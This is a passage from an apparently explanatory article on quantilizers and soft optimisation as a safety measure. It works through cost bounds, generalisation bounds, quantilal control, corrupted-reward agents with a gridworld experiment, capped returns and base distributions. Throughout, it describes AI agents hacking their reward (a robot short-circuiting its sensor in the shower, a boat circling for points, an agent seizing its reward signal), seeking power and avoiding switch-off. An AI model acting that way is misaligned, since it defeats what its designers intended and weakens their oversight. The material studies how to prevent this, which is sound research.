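At q = 0.5 the agent keeps too many plans, most of them mediocre. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 is too strict, because discarding ninety skilled plans gains the agent only 1.8 points of proxy reward and raises the exploit's share of the kept plans from one in a hundred to one in ten.

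The best-guarantee rule finds the right cut if the designers know k. The expected excess equals 1 at a threshold of 70.2, which falls in the gap between the ordinary and skilled plans, so the agent keeps the top 100. Any estimate of k between 0.02 and 3.02 gives this cut, so the designers could underestimate k by a factor of nearly fifty without any effect. But at an estimate of 0.019, the rule switches to q = 0.001 and the agent takes the exploit every time, because the guarantee calculated from this estimate is 100 − 19 = 81, compared with 80.2 − 0.19 = 80.01 for keeping the top 100.

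*Embedded Agency* describes the accepted level of risk as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance", and warns that the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. As designers lower q, the fraction of actions kept, they see the proxy reward keep improving and may see no harm until late. Suppose that one base action in a million is a disaster, that all the disasters rank at the very top, and that the designers test each setting on 100 choices. Their chance of seeing a disaster is about one in a thousand at q = 0.1, one in a hundred at 0.01 and one in ten at 0.001. They could easily conclude from these trials that being more selective adds no risk. At 0.0001, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 choices is 63 per cent, and at 0.00001 it is nearly certain.

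Sometimes no fraction works. If the only way to score well on the proxy is to do harm, any fraction small enough to be useful contains mostly harmful actions, and the designers need a better proxy.

Designers can also make a good cut more likely by how they set the task. Suppose the goal is to make one paperclip, and the score is capped at one paperclip. The designers leave a robotic arm and simple machinery for melting and stretching steel within the agent's reach. They can see at least one safe way to get the maximum score, and there are probably many similar ones. A bizarre plan can't score higher than these, so it can't push them out of the kept fraction. This relies on people judging correctly that the safe plan would work, which is more plausible for making a paperclip than for curing cancer.

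### Measuring how far to trust the proxy

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, objects to the cost budget because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes setting q from a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Designers can get such a bound by keeping some labelled cases out of training, measuring the model's error on them and adding a margin for sampling error.

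In Gillen's setting, the true reward of each policy lies between 0 and 1. The agent has a learned model, φ, which gives a probability density over the possible true rewards of each policy instead of a single score. The bound is

E_P[−log φ(V_true(π) | π)] ≤ B

where V_true(π) is the true reward of policy π. The expression inside the brackets is small when the model gives high density to the right answer, so a low B means that the model is usually right about policies from the base distribution.

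Gillen then applies Taylor's proof with this error in the place of cost. Costs must not be negative, but the error is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. He therefore adds a constant, C, which must be the logarithm of the highest density that the model ever assigns. (His text defines C with the opposite sign, which would make the negative values worse.) If no probability ratio exceeds 1/q, the model's average error on the policies that the agent chooses satisfies

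E_Q[−log φ(V_true(π) | π)] ≤ (B + C)/q − C

Suppose C = 2 and B = −1. The average log density of the true reward on base policies is then at least 1, which corresponds to a density of about 2.7. At q = 0.5, the limit on the error is 2 − 2 = 0, which corresponds to a density of 1. A model that always predicted a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 would do as well. At q = 0.25, the density may fall to about 0.14, so the model could be badly wrong about the chosen policies.

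In the last step, Gillen takes each possible distribution over policies and finds, among the reward functions that satisfy the limit, the one under which the agent does worst. The agent uses the distribution with the best worst-case result. Being more selective raises the apparent reward, but more reward functions then satisfy the limit, including some under which the agent does worse. A more accurate model rules out more reward functions, so the agent can be more selective. The post's name refers to the fact that an agent does acceptably on a larger range of reward functions when it optimises less hard.

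Gillen illustrates the argument with diagrams that order policies from left to right by expected proxy value. Near the right edge, the true value stops following the proxy. A 40 per cent quantilizer appears as a block of equal probability over the rightmost 40 per cent. In his toy examples, he gives each policy's value a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) and finds the best strategy numerically. Some of the solutions are exactly quantilizers, while others also drop policies at the far right, where the estimates are too noisy. He states that if the designers instead have a limit k on the average distance between proxy and true reward, the best strategy is always a quantilizer, which leads back to the best-guarantee rule.

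That simpler version shows how much evidence a small q requires. Suppose evaluators find the true reward of 1,000 policies drawn from the base distribution, and the proxy is exactly right on all of them. If no error can exceed 1, they can be 95 per cent confident that the average error is below about 0.003. The expected error on the agent's choices is then at most 0.06 at q = 0.05, which is a useful limit. At q = 0.003 the limit rises to 1, which is no better than the maximum already assumed. So even a perfect test record on n policies gives no useful guarantee when the kept fraction is near 3/n or below. The test also depends on the evaluators being able to recognise the relevant harms.

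Bounds that come from theory alone can be much looser. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16 per cent, though the estimated true error is 1.8 per cent. For his own examples, he made up a bound more than ten times the actual expected error. If designers with a cost budget overestimate k by a factor of nine, they must use q = 0.09 where 0.01 would have been safe. If rewards are normally distributed, this lowers the average reward from 2.665 standard deviations above the mean to 1.80. One commenter on Gillen's post blamed classical learning theory, which predicts that neural networks will fit their training data but fail on new cases, when in practice they often succeed.

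Another commenter argued that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. A penalty on KL divergence, for example, is the best response to a different set of possible reward errors. The important worst case is the one that resembles the errors designers face in practice. Gillen agreed, and replied that the limit in his version has an intuitive meaning and that nobody has to guess its size. He seems right about the size, but designers still have to choose which kind of error to measure, and his own results show that a different choice can make something other than a quantilizer the best strategy.

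Another comment was that people will be tempted to make an agent slightly more selective, because this always brings a little more reward for a little more risk, and by the time anyone notices serious harm it may be too late. Gillen thought people might be less inclined to tamper with a calculated q than with one set by hand. But a developer who wants a more capable agent can still adopt a more optimistic B.

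### Dividing selectivity over a sequence

All three rules assume that q applies to one choice. Over T separate choices the probability ratio can reach (1/q)^T, so designers who want to keep it at or below some number R need

q ≥ R^(−1/T)

at every step. With R = 100 and ten steps, q must be at least 0.63, so the agent can discard only the worst 37 per cent of its options each time. With a hundred steps, it can discard only the worst 4.5 per cent.

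Splitting the selectivity equally in this way is wasteful. Suppose the steps' rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the proxy reward for the sequence is their sum. The table gives the average total in standard deviations of a single step's reward, with the overall ratio capped at 100 throughout.

| Steps | q at each step | Average total, steps quantilized separately | Average total, whole sequence quantilized with q = 0.01 |
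|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 9.9 | 26.7 |

Treating the whole sequence as one action does better because the agent can be very selective at one step and relaxed at another. But an agent usually can't draw a complete sequence in advance, because it has to react to what happens. The action must therefore be a *policy*, a rule that gives a response to every situation the agent might meet, and there are far too many policies to list and rank.

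Gillen suggests drawing the plan one piece at a time from the distribution that a whole-plan quantilizer would have produced. When no plans tie at the threshold, the first action a then has probability

Q(a) = P(a) × P(total reward is in the kept fraction | a)/q

and each later action follows in the same way, given the earlier ones. In the earlier example of picking two numbers between 0 and 1 with q = 1/8, the kept pairs are those with a sum above 1.5. If the first number is 1, the agent was 4 times as likely to pick it as the base distribution was, and the second number must then be above 0.5, which adds a factor of 2. If the first number is 0.6, its ratio is only 0.8, but the second number must be above 0.9, which adds a factor of 10. The product is 8 both times.

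This gives exactly the distribution of the whole-plan quantilizer, so the 1/q limit holds without any assumption about how costs combine. But at each step the agent has to know how likely the base distribution is to finish in the kept fraction from there. A commenter doubted that planners could often break plans into pieces without approximation. Gillen hoped that approximate versions would have little effect on q but had not proved this.

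### Quantilal control

In a 2018 LessWrong post, Kosoy described *quantilal control*, a version of quantilization that avoids ranking whole policies. It applies to finite Markov decision processes in which each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. Both add up over time, usually with less weight on later steps. A trusted *reference policy* takes the place of the base distribution, and the designers assume that its expected total penalty is at most k.

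Write Z_π(s) for the weighted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and Z_ref(s) for the reference policy's share. As with single actions, the worst case is a penalty concentrated where the ratio, here Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s), is highest. The guaranteed true reward of π is therefore

Σ Z_π(s)R(s) − k × max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in state s. A quantilal policy is one that maximises this quantity. It is the best-guarantee rule again, with the highest ratio in the place of 1/q. Nobody has to choose q in advance, because the maximisation settles how far the agent should depart from the reference policy.

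For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in a laboratory and nothing in the office or the corridor. It can reach the laboratory only from the corridor, and it must leave after one step. The reference policy spends 90 per cent of its time in the office and 5 per cent in each of the other two places. If the robot could move freely, an ordinary quantilizer over states with q = 0.05 would keep it in the laboratory all the time. Under these limits, it can at most alternate between the laboratory and the corridor, spending half its time in each over a long run. That is ten times the reference policy's share, so alternating has a guarantee of 0.5 − 10k, compared with 0.05 − k for the reference policy. The robot should alternate if k is below 0.05 and copy the reference policy if k is above it.

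Because of this restriction on movement, a quantilal policy can't in general be described as sampling from the top fraction of anything. Kosoy shows that it still shares several convenient properties with an ordinary optimal policy. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If the weight on future steps shrinks by a constant factor per step, there is one that depends on the state alone. The guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and k. If the reference policy also depends on the state alone, the value converges to a limit as the agent becomes more patient. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may need to randomise to spread its time over enough states.

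Kosoy's algorithm computes the guaranteed value by finding the penalties an adversary would choose to leave the agent worst off, even when the agent responds as well as it can. The reference policy's expected penalty must stay within its limit. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The algorithm then recovers the policy by forcing the agent to take a given action in a given state with at least some probability and checking whether the guaranteed value drops. Repeating this for each state and action in turn gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. Kosoy later found a way to compute an optimal policy exactly.

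The designers need to know the transition probabilities and the share of time the reference policy spends in every state to do the calculation. They must also define the states in enough detail that the harm of each can be judged on its own. In Taylor's example of the program that spells out dangerous code through its trades, recording only the current price in each state would not be enough, because no single price is harmful. Recording every trade so far would be enough, but after a million trades there would be 2 to the power of a million possible states. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would then take too long to run.

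## Using a fixed reward threshold instead of a fixed fraction

The cost budget and the best-guarantee rule both set the fraction of actions to keep, and the base distribution then determines the reward threshold. Designers can instead choose a threshold δ directly, such as the score of a decent human game. The agent then draws from the base distribution until it gets an action with a proxy reward of at least δ. Such an agent is a satisficer that has to choose at random among the acceptable actions.

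The kept fraction is now P(U ≥ δ), so it depends on how well ordinary actions score. Each kept action becomes 1/P(U ≥ δ) times as likely as under the base distribution, and the limit on expected cost becomes k/P(U ≥ δ). The table shows which of the hundred plans a fixed fraction and a fixed threshold each keep if all the scores shift.

| Scores of all plans | Plans kept, q = 0.05 | Plans kept, δ = 96 | Probability ratio, δ = 96 |
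|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points higher | 96 to 100 | 86 to 100 | 6.7 |
| Unchanged | 96 to 100 | 96 to 100 | 20 |
| 4 points lower | 96 to 100 | 100 only | 100 |
| 10 points lower | 96 to 100 | None | None |

When scores fall, the fixed-fraction agent accepts a lower reward, while the fixed-threshold agent takes a bigger risk to get the same reward. If only one base action in a million reaches the threshold δ, the limit on expected cost is a million times k, which is almost useless, and the few actions that reach δ may all be errors.

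A fixed threshold is still convenient because the agent can compare a single action's reward with δ without knowing how any other action scores. Designers can also set a minimum fraction of actions to keep, and have the agent lower its threshold whenever a smaller fraction would qualify. This restores a limit on the probability ratio, but the agent will sometimes accept rewards below δ.

### When some rewards are corrupt

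*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes conditions under which a fixed threshold does come with a useful guarantee. The agent moves among a finite set of states, S. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, which is the proxy reward in this setting. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

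The performance measure is *regret*, the average true reward per step that an agent loses in the long run compared with the best agent that knows the true rewards.

Without some restriction on the corruption, no agent can do well. Any world has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards average 0.5 per step across the two. Everitt and colleagues conclude that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For instance, if the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

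They therefore assume that at most m states are corrupt (they call this number q). They don't limit the size of the error, because in cases like the shower the observed reward is at its maximum while the true reward may be zero.

This assumption isn't enough to protect a maximiser, which may settle in a corrupt state and stay there, or an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Once the second agent has seen every state, it usually prefers one of them, but that state could be nearly worthless in a world consistent with everything the agent has seen. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states that might be corrupt.

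The *quantilising agent* instead moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

### The best threshold

The guarantee for this agent also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. The last assumption means that for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more.

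Let N be the number of states with an observed reward of at least δ. At most m of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of zero. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ(1 − m/N)

Since high rewards are common, N is at least (1 − δ)|S|. Writing x for m/|S|, the largest possible share of corrupt states, this gives

average true reward ≥ δ[1 − x/(1 − δ)]

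Raising δ increases the reward of the honest states but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − x/(1 − δ)², which is zero at

δ = 1 − √(m/|S|)

At this threshold the average true reward is at least (1 − √x)². No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))²

| Largest share of corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Limit on regret |
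|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The step from N to (1 − δ)|S| has a small gap because the assumption is about true rewards, but N counts observed ones, and corruption could hide a good state by lowering its observed reward. The result still holds because a corrupt state can't both hide a good reward and inflate a bad one, and inflating does more damage at the best threshold.

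This is close to the limit on expected cost from Taylor's proof. With a uniform base distribution over the states, the base cost k is at most m/|S| and the kept fraction q is N/|S|, so k/q is at most m/N. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common, which stops the kept fraction from becoming too small.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, and δ is 0.968. The assumption ensures that at least 32 states have a true reward of at least δ. If the assumption fails and only one uncorrupted state has a reward that high, the agent picks the corrupt state half the time. If none does, it picks the corrupt state every time, like a maximiser. An agent that always kept the top 32 states would pick the corrupt one at most 1/32 of the time, however low the other states' rewards were. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that losses may be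 much larger when high-reward states are scarce. They think a weaker form of the assumption may hold in many practical situations, because there are usually many ways to get reward even when rewards are sparse.

The agent can avoid relying on this assumption by exploring first and then choosing the threshold with the highest guarantee. The guarantee δ(1 − m/N) holds at every threshold, and after exploring, the agent knows N for each one. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 states give a reward of 0.6, one uncorrupted state gives 0.97, the corrupt state appears to give 1, and the rest give 0. A threshold of 0.97 includes two states and guarantees 0.485. A threshold of 0.6 includes 502 states and guarantees 0.599, so the agent should use the lower threshold.

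This rule follows from the proof but does not appear in the paper. The paper leaves open how an agent could adapt δ over time instead of being given it as a parameter. The rule still requires the designers to know m. They could instead tie the threshold to the largest reward seen so far, but then one extreme reward could move the threshold.

### Why softmax and epsilon-greedy choice don't help

Many reinforcement learning agents already choose partly at random. An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. A *softmax* agent can take any action but is more likely to take those it rates higher.

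Everitt and colleagues show that neither method offers the same protection as quantilising. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of zero. Both agents rate the 99 actions higher. Making the agents more random doesn't help, because a completely random action still leads to the corrupt state 99 per cent of the time. The quantilising agent gives the two states equal probability however many actions lead to each, so it loses only about half of the available reward.

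This protection depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If they treated each of 100 places to stand in the shower as a separate state, m would be 100 instead of 1, and the robot would be far more likely to end up in the shower.

Randomising also helps only if corruption tends to occur in the states the agent would otherwise choose. If corrupt states were distributed at random, picking one high-scoring state would on average be as good as picking randomly among several. But in the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states are the ones a maximiser prefers.

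### Choosing among policies

Most agents can't earn a high reward by staying in one state. A boat, for example, has to go round the course. Extending the method to policies, by picking at random among those with a high observed reward, may give no protection. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from it.

Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to get their rewards from different states. Let d(s) be the long-run share of time a policy spends in state s. That state contributes d(s) times its observed reward to the policy's average reward. A set of n states *supports* the policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/n, so that together they contribute at least δ. For example, suppose a policy goes round a loop of four states, two of which give a reward of 1 and two of which give 0. Each rewarding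 state contributes 0.25, so those two states support the policy at level 0.5.

The general agent then works as follows:

1. It estimates the long-run value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and how much each state contributes.
2. It chooses sets of states that don't overlap, each supporting some policy at level δ, so that together they cover as many states as possible.
3. It picks one of the covered states at random and follows the policy which that state's set supports.

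The average true reward is again at least δ(1 − m/N), where N is the number of covered states. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the agent finds three sets of 4, 4 and 2 states, with one corrupt state among the ten. If the corrupt state is in the set of two, the agent picks that set with probability 0.2 and may lose half of δ. If it is in a set of four, the agent picks that set with probability 0.4 and may lose a quarter of δ. The expected loss is at most a tenth of δ in both cases, so the average true reward is at least 0.45.

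The guarantee is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states gets only a small contribution from each. There may then be no sets that qualify unless δ is close to zero. The agent is also purely theoretical, since even a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has about 3 × 10^17 policies that assign one move to each tile.

Everitt and colleagues speculate that this kind of agent would do well in the boat race. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than racing properly, so a threshold slightly below the maximum would admit many policies that win the race. An agent that has taken control of its own reward signal might be able to give itself far more reward than any legitimate policy earns. The threshold would then have to be much lower than the maximum, although policies that take control of the signal may also be rare because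 they require very deliberate sequences of actions.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 each, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it got no reward for walking into a wall.

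The experiments compared quantilizers using thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action. One version chose actions by epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and the other by softmax. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row is a separate calculation of what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

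| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The epsilon-greedy agent got stuck on the corrupt tile, and the softmax agent spent most of its time there. The quantilising agents earned much more true reward, especially with two or four goals, but their results varied widely between runs. This variation is expected if an agent picks a tile once and stays there, because it then earns either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing. With four goals, the agent should settle permanently on the corrupt tile in about one run in five.

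With one corrupt tile out of 25, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and guarantees an average true reward of 0.64. However, this guarantee assumes that at least five tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more and at least half have 0.5 or more. The grid doesn't meet that assumption, because most of its tiles have a reward of 0.1.

Scarce rewards explain why an even choice with one goal earns only 0.45, but not why the recommended threshold earned 0.049 when a threshold of 0.2 earned 0.378. Goal tiles give a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, so all three thresholds allow exactly the same tiles. With an average of 0.049, at most about five runs in 100 can have settled on the goal, when about 50 should have. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

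The long version of the paper says that the best threshold varies with the number of goals but does not explain why. The conference version includes only the four-goal results and says that different thresholds give similar results. The front page of *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's software that ran the experiment, does not explain the variation either, and its list of agents omits the quantilising one. The figures suggest that the program did not follow the definition. With one goal and δ = 0.2, the average observed reward was 0.838, although an agent that stays on any admitted tile should get at least 0.9. The one-goal results are therefore poor evidence about which threshold to use.

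### Capping the return

The exploring agent needs to visit every state, and the general agent needs to evaluate every policy, both of which are impractical for a large problem. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Benjamin Kolb (2025) proposed one possible method in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project plan for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He had taken part in the camp's 2023 edition, where Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) investigated variations of the quantilizer, as described in *AISC team report*. No results from the 2025 project seem to have appeared.

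Kolb applies the threshold to a complete *trajectory*, meaning everything the agent does and everything that happens to it in one run. The trajectory's *return*, R, is the sum of its rewards. The agent should sample from the trajectories that a trusted reference policy would produce, keeping only those with R of at least δ. If F(δ) is the probability that the reference policy's return is below δ, the kept fraction is 1 − F(δ). (Kolb gives the kept fraction as F(δ), which is the share discarded.) For example, if 95 per cent of the reference policy's trajectories have returns below δ, the kept fraction is 0.05.

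The condition gives a weight of 1 to every trajectory that reaches δ and 0 to every other one. Learning algorithms have difficulty with such a sudden jump, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth curve,

weight = σ((R − δ)/α)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and α determines how gradual the rise is. As α shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the original jump. An established family of algorithms already handles weights of the form e^R, and one can use them here by replacing the return R with the logarithm of the new weight.

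This effectively caps the return. With δ = 10 and α = 1, a return of 5 becomes about −5.01, 10 becomes −0.69 and 15 becomes −0.01. A return of 1,000 becomes practically zero, so the agent gains almost nothing by going from 15 to 1,000. With the usual weight of e^R, the same increase would make a trajectory e^985 times more likely relative to its probability under the reference policy. The capped weight never exceeds 1, so if the agent fully controls what happens, it can't multiply any trajectory's probability under the reference policy by more than 1 divided by the average weight under that policy.

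The cap must apply to the total reward. A reward that is valuable while the total is below δ has no value once the total has passed δ, so the agent has to keep track of the reward it has already received. Kolb suggests storing the running total as part of the state and giving it as reward at the end.

Chance events cause a more serious difficulty because the agent can't control them. Suppose the threshold is 50, a safe action always gives a reward of 40, and a gamble gives 60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Every trajectory that reaches 50 contains a successful gamble, so an agent that copies the actions in those trajectories always gambles and averages a reward of 6 instead of 40. Kolb notes that soft Q-learning, the algorithm he wants to adapt, already includes a correction for this kind of risk-seeking, but he thinks the capped version would ideally need further adjustments.

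A fixed threshold can also make an agent much more selective after bad luck. Suppose a run begins with a coin toss. After heads, every action the reference policy might take reaches δ. After tails, only one action in a thousand does, and that action is cheating. An agent that must reach δ always cheats after tails, so it cheats in half of its runs, compared with one in 2,000 for the reference policy. This is a thousandfold increase, even though the kept fraction is about 0.5, which would seem to limit any trajectory to becoming about twice as likely.

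Correcting for risk-seeking before the toss doesn't prevent this, because the agent decides to cheat after it knows the result. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies would avoid the problem. The policy of cheating after tails has a base probability of one in a thousand, so with q = 0.5 the agent would adopt it at most one time in 500.

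## Choosing the base distribution

Actions drawn from the base distribution have to do little harm on average, and good actions have to be fairly common among them. These demands conflict, because an agent that achieves very little also tends to do very little harm.

Almost any random sequence of motor commands leaves a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, even if its task is only to make coffee. If one random sequence in a trillion makes coffee and one in a billion injures someone, a quantilizer with these sequences as its base distribution needs a q of about one in a trillion to make coffee reliably. The upper limit on its chance of injuring someone is then about 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The base distribution could instead come from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time. If the proxy reward ranks their successes first,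 a quantilizer with q = 0.25 makes coffee every time, and it injures someone at most four times as often as they do.

More generally, suppose good actions have a total base probability of g and rank at the top. If the designers set q to g and disasters have a base probability of p, the agent's chance of causing a disaster is at most p/g. Shifting the base distribution toward more timid actions therefore helps only if it makes disasters rarer by a larger factor than good actions.

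### How many bits of choice a quantilizer has

In 2021, a contributor to LessWrong argued that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser limited to log2(1/q) bits of choice, where one bit is a choice between two options. This limit is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and about 20 bits at q = 0.000001.

The argument compares a quantilizer with an agent that uses the best strategy someone can specify in n bits. If about one random strategy in 2^n is equivalent to that strategy, a quantilizer with q = 2^−n does at least as well, because it keeps only strategies that are at least as good. Conversely, the agent can match a quantilizer by picking from a long list of strategies that a fixed random number generator draws from the base distribution. At q = 0.01, the first 500 entries include one from the top 1 per cent with a probability of over 99 per cent, and specifying its place in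 the list takes about nine bits. The two agents therefore match to within a few bits, and the gap doesn't grow as q shrinks.

MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was not satisfied with the idea, so the contributor judged quantilizers a failure.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are safe or capable only relative to a base distribution. In the coffee example, the quantilizer with q = 0.25 is equivalent to a system that imitates people and gets its random seed from a superintelligence that can output only two bits. That seems much safer than letting a superintelligence send two bits of its choosing to the outside world, because each of the four possible messages leads to something a person might have done with the joystick.

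The first half of the argument also fails when the base distribution is human behaviour. "Build a maximiser and run it" is a short description, but people may do it far less often than its length would suggest. If so, the optimiser with a few bits can choose this strategy, but the quantilizer almost never will.

Counting bits is a good way to see how much the base distribution has to contribute. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices between two options. If the base distribution is random choice, all 20 are correct about once in a million attempts, so the agent has to supply 20 bits. If it is the behaviour of people who get each choice right 90 per cent of the time, 12 per cent of attempts succeed, and the agent has to supply only three bits. A quantilizer with a moderate q can improve on the base distribution's competence, but it can't create much of its own.

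### Uniform distributions and power-seeking

A uniform distribution needs no data about people, but it depends on how the designers divide up the options, as the number of corrupt states does in the shower example. If an agent can wait, file a report or send a misleading email, listing 98 wordings of the email separately raises the email's total base probability from one third to 98 per cent. Continuous quantities have the same problem. For a drive of 100 kilometres at between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, the probability of going faster than 75 is one half under a uniform distribution over speeds, but one third under a uniform distribution over journey times.

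Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers with a uniform base distribution also tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open. They illustrate this kind of result with a version of Pac-Man in which either a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and the table shows how many of the six make the quantilizer favour survival.

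| Kept fraction q | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem covers two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A, meaning that swapping A with any one of n parts of B leaves the overall set of options unchanged. Here A is death and B is the two fruits, so n is 2. Of all the ways to reassign any given set of scores among the outcomes, those that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those with the opposite effect by at least n to one. If survival led to 500 times as many outcomes as death, the ratio would be at least 500 to one.

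The agent in the last row, which ignores the scores, also favours survival, only because there are two fruits and one ghost. Much of the tendency therefore comes from the uniform distribution itself. The theorem also counts every assignment of scores equally, whereas designers choose theirs for a reason, and it doesn't measure how strongly the agent prefers B, only how many assignments favour it. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world, and that a tendency over immediate actions seems less worrying than one over final outcomes.

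Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency affects any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. A critic of Turner's earlier writing had seen no formal proof that it affects every scheme based on expected utility. The new proof doesn't cover a quantilizer with an uneven base distribution, because such a quantilizer also uses the base probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or continue in one of two ways, and people in its position switch off 98 per cent of the time and choose each of the others 1 per cent of the time. With q = 0.05, the agent switches off with a probability of at least 0.6 under all six assignments of the scores. The two ways of continuing have a total base probability of only 0.02, so even when switching off scores lowest, it makes up the other 0.03 of the kept fraction. With q = 0.02, the two ways of continuing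 can fill the kept fraction, and the agent never switches off if that option scores lowest.

### Human behaviour and models of it

Recorded human actions settle how to weight the possible actions, because they show how often people took each one. Carey used these records for his three games. But such records only cover situations that people have faced, so an agent in a new situation needs a model that predicts what people would do there. A language model trained to predict text, but not yet trained on a reward, is a very broad model of this kind.

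| Base distribution | Where good actions are common | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over actions | Very simple tasks | Harmful options that are numerous or listed many times |
| Recorded human actions | Tasks people can already do, in familiar situations | Harm that the recorded people did |
| Model trained to imitate chosen people | The same tasks, in some new situations too | Harm those people do, plus the model's errors |
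| Language model before reward training | Many tasks that people do in writing | Anything its training text makes likely, plus the model's errors |

A language model's training text includes fraud and fiction as well as careful work, so designers who want a trusted distribution have to steer the model towards trustworthy writers. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, warned that the actions of very capable agents are riskier to sample from, and that a model steered towards such agents is more likely to produce the actions of a misaligned or deceptive one by accident.

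Jermyn also doubted that quantilizing would be competitive, because it takes a lot of computing power to add a few bits of optimisation. At q = 0.01, an agent that samples until it finds an action in the kept fraction needs 100 draws on average to gain 6.6 bits. Gaining another 6.6 bits would raise the average to 10,000 draws. Jermyn thought it would probably be better to use the computing power to train a bigger model for longer, and concluded that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment.

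A commenter answered that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model, not safer than the model. On this view, the drawback matters less than whether the training distribution is safe. Developers could perhaps avoid the drawback by training a second model on the selected outputs, though this would weaken the cap of 1/q, as it did for Carey's networks.

### Estimating the base cost

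Even for a distribution that looks safe, k is hard to establish. Suppose disasters have a base probability of p, and evaluators examine n independent draws and find none. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n.

If the designers will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at q = 0.01, p must be no more than one in a million. To confirm this, they need about 3 million draws without a disaster. At one draw a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take 25 years to check them. If one of the draws is a disaster, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. If none is, but q is lowered to 0.001, it rises to 30 million.

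Human records are rarely this large. Carey's biggest dataset had 3,835 games. If a particular kind of disaster had occurred in none of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its base probability would be about 0.0008, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still cause that disaster up to 8 per cent of the time. With the 380 pinball games, that maximum would rise to 79 per cent.

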